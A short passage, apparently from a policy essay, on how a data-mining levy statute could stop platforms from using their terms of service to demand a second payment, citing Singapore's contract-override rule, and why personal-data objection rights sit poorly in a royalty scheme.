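Lawmakers could deal with some of these claims in the same statute. Singapore already stops contracts from overriding its exception, and a country with a levy could likewise stop platforms from using their terms of service to demand a second payment. Platforms still wouldn't have to hand over their files. A right to object to the use of personal data doesn't fit into a royalty scheme, because the person named in a post may want the information removed rather than be paid for it.
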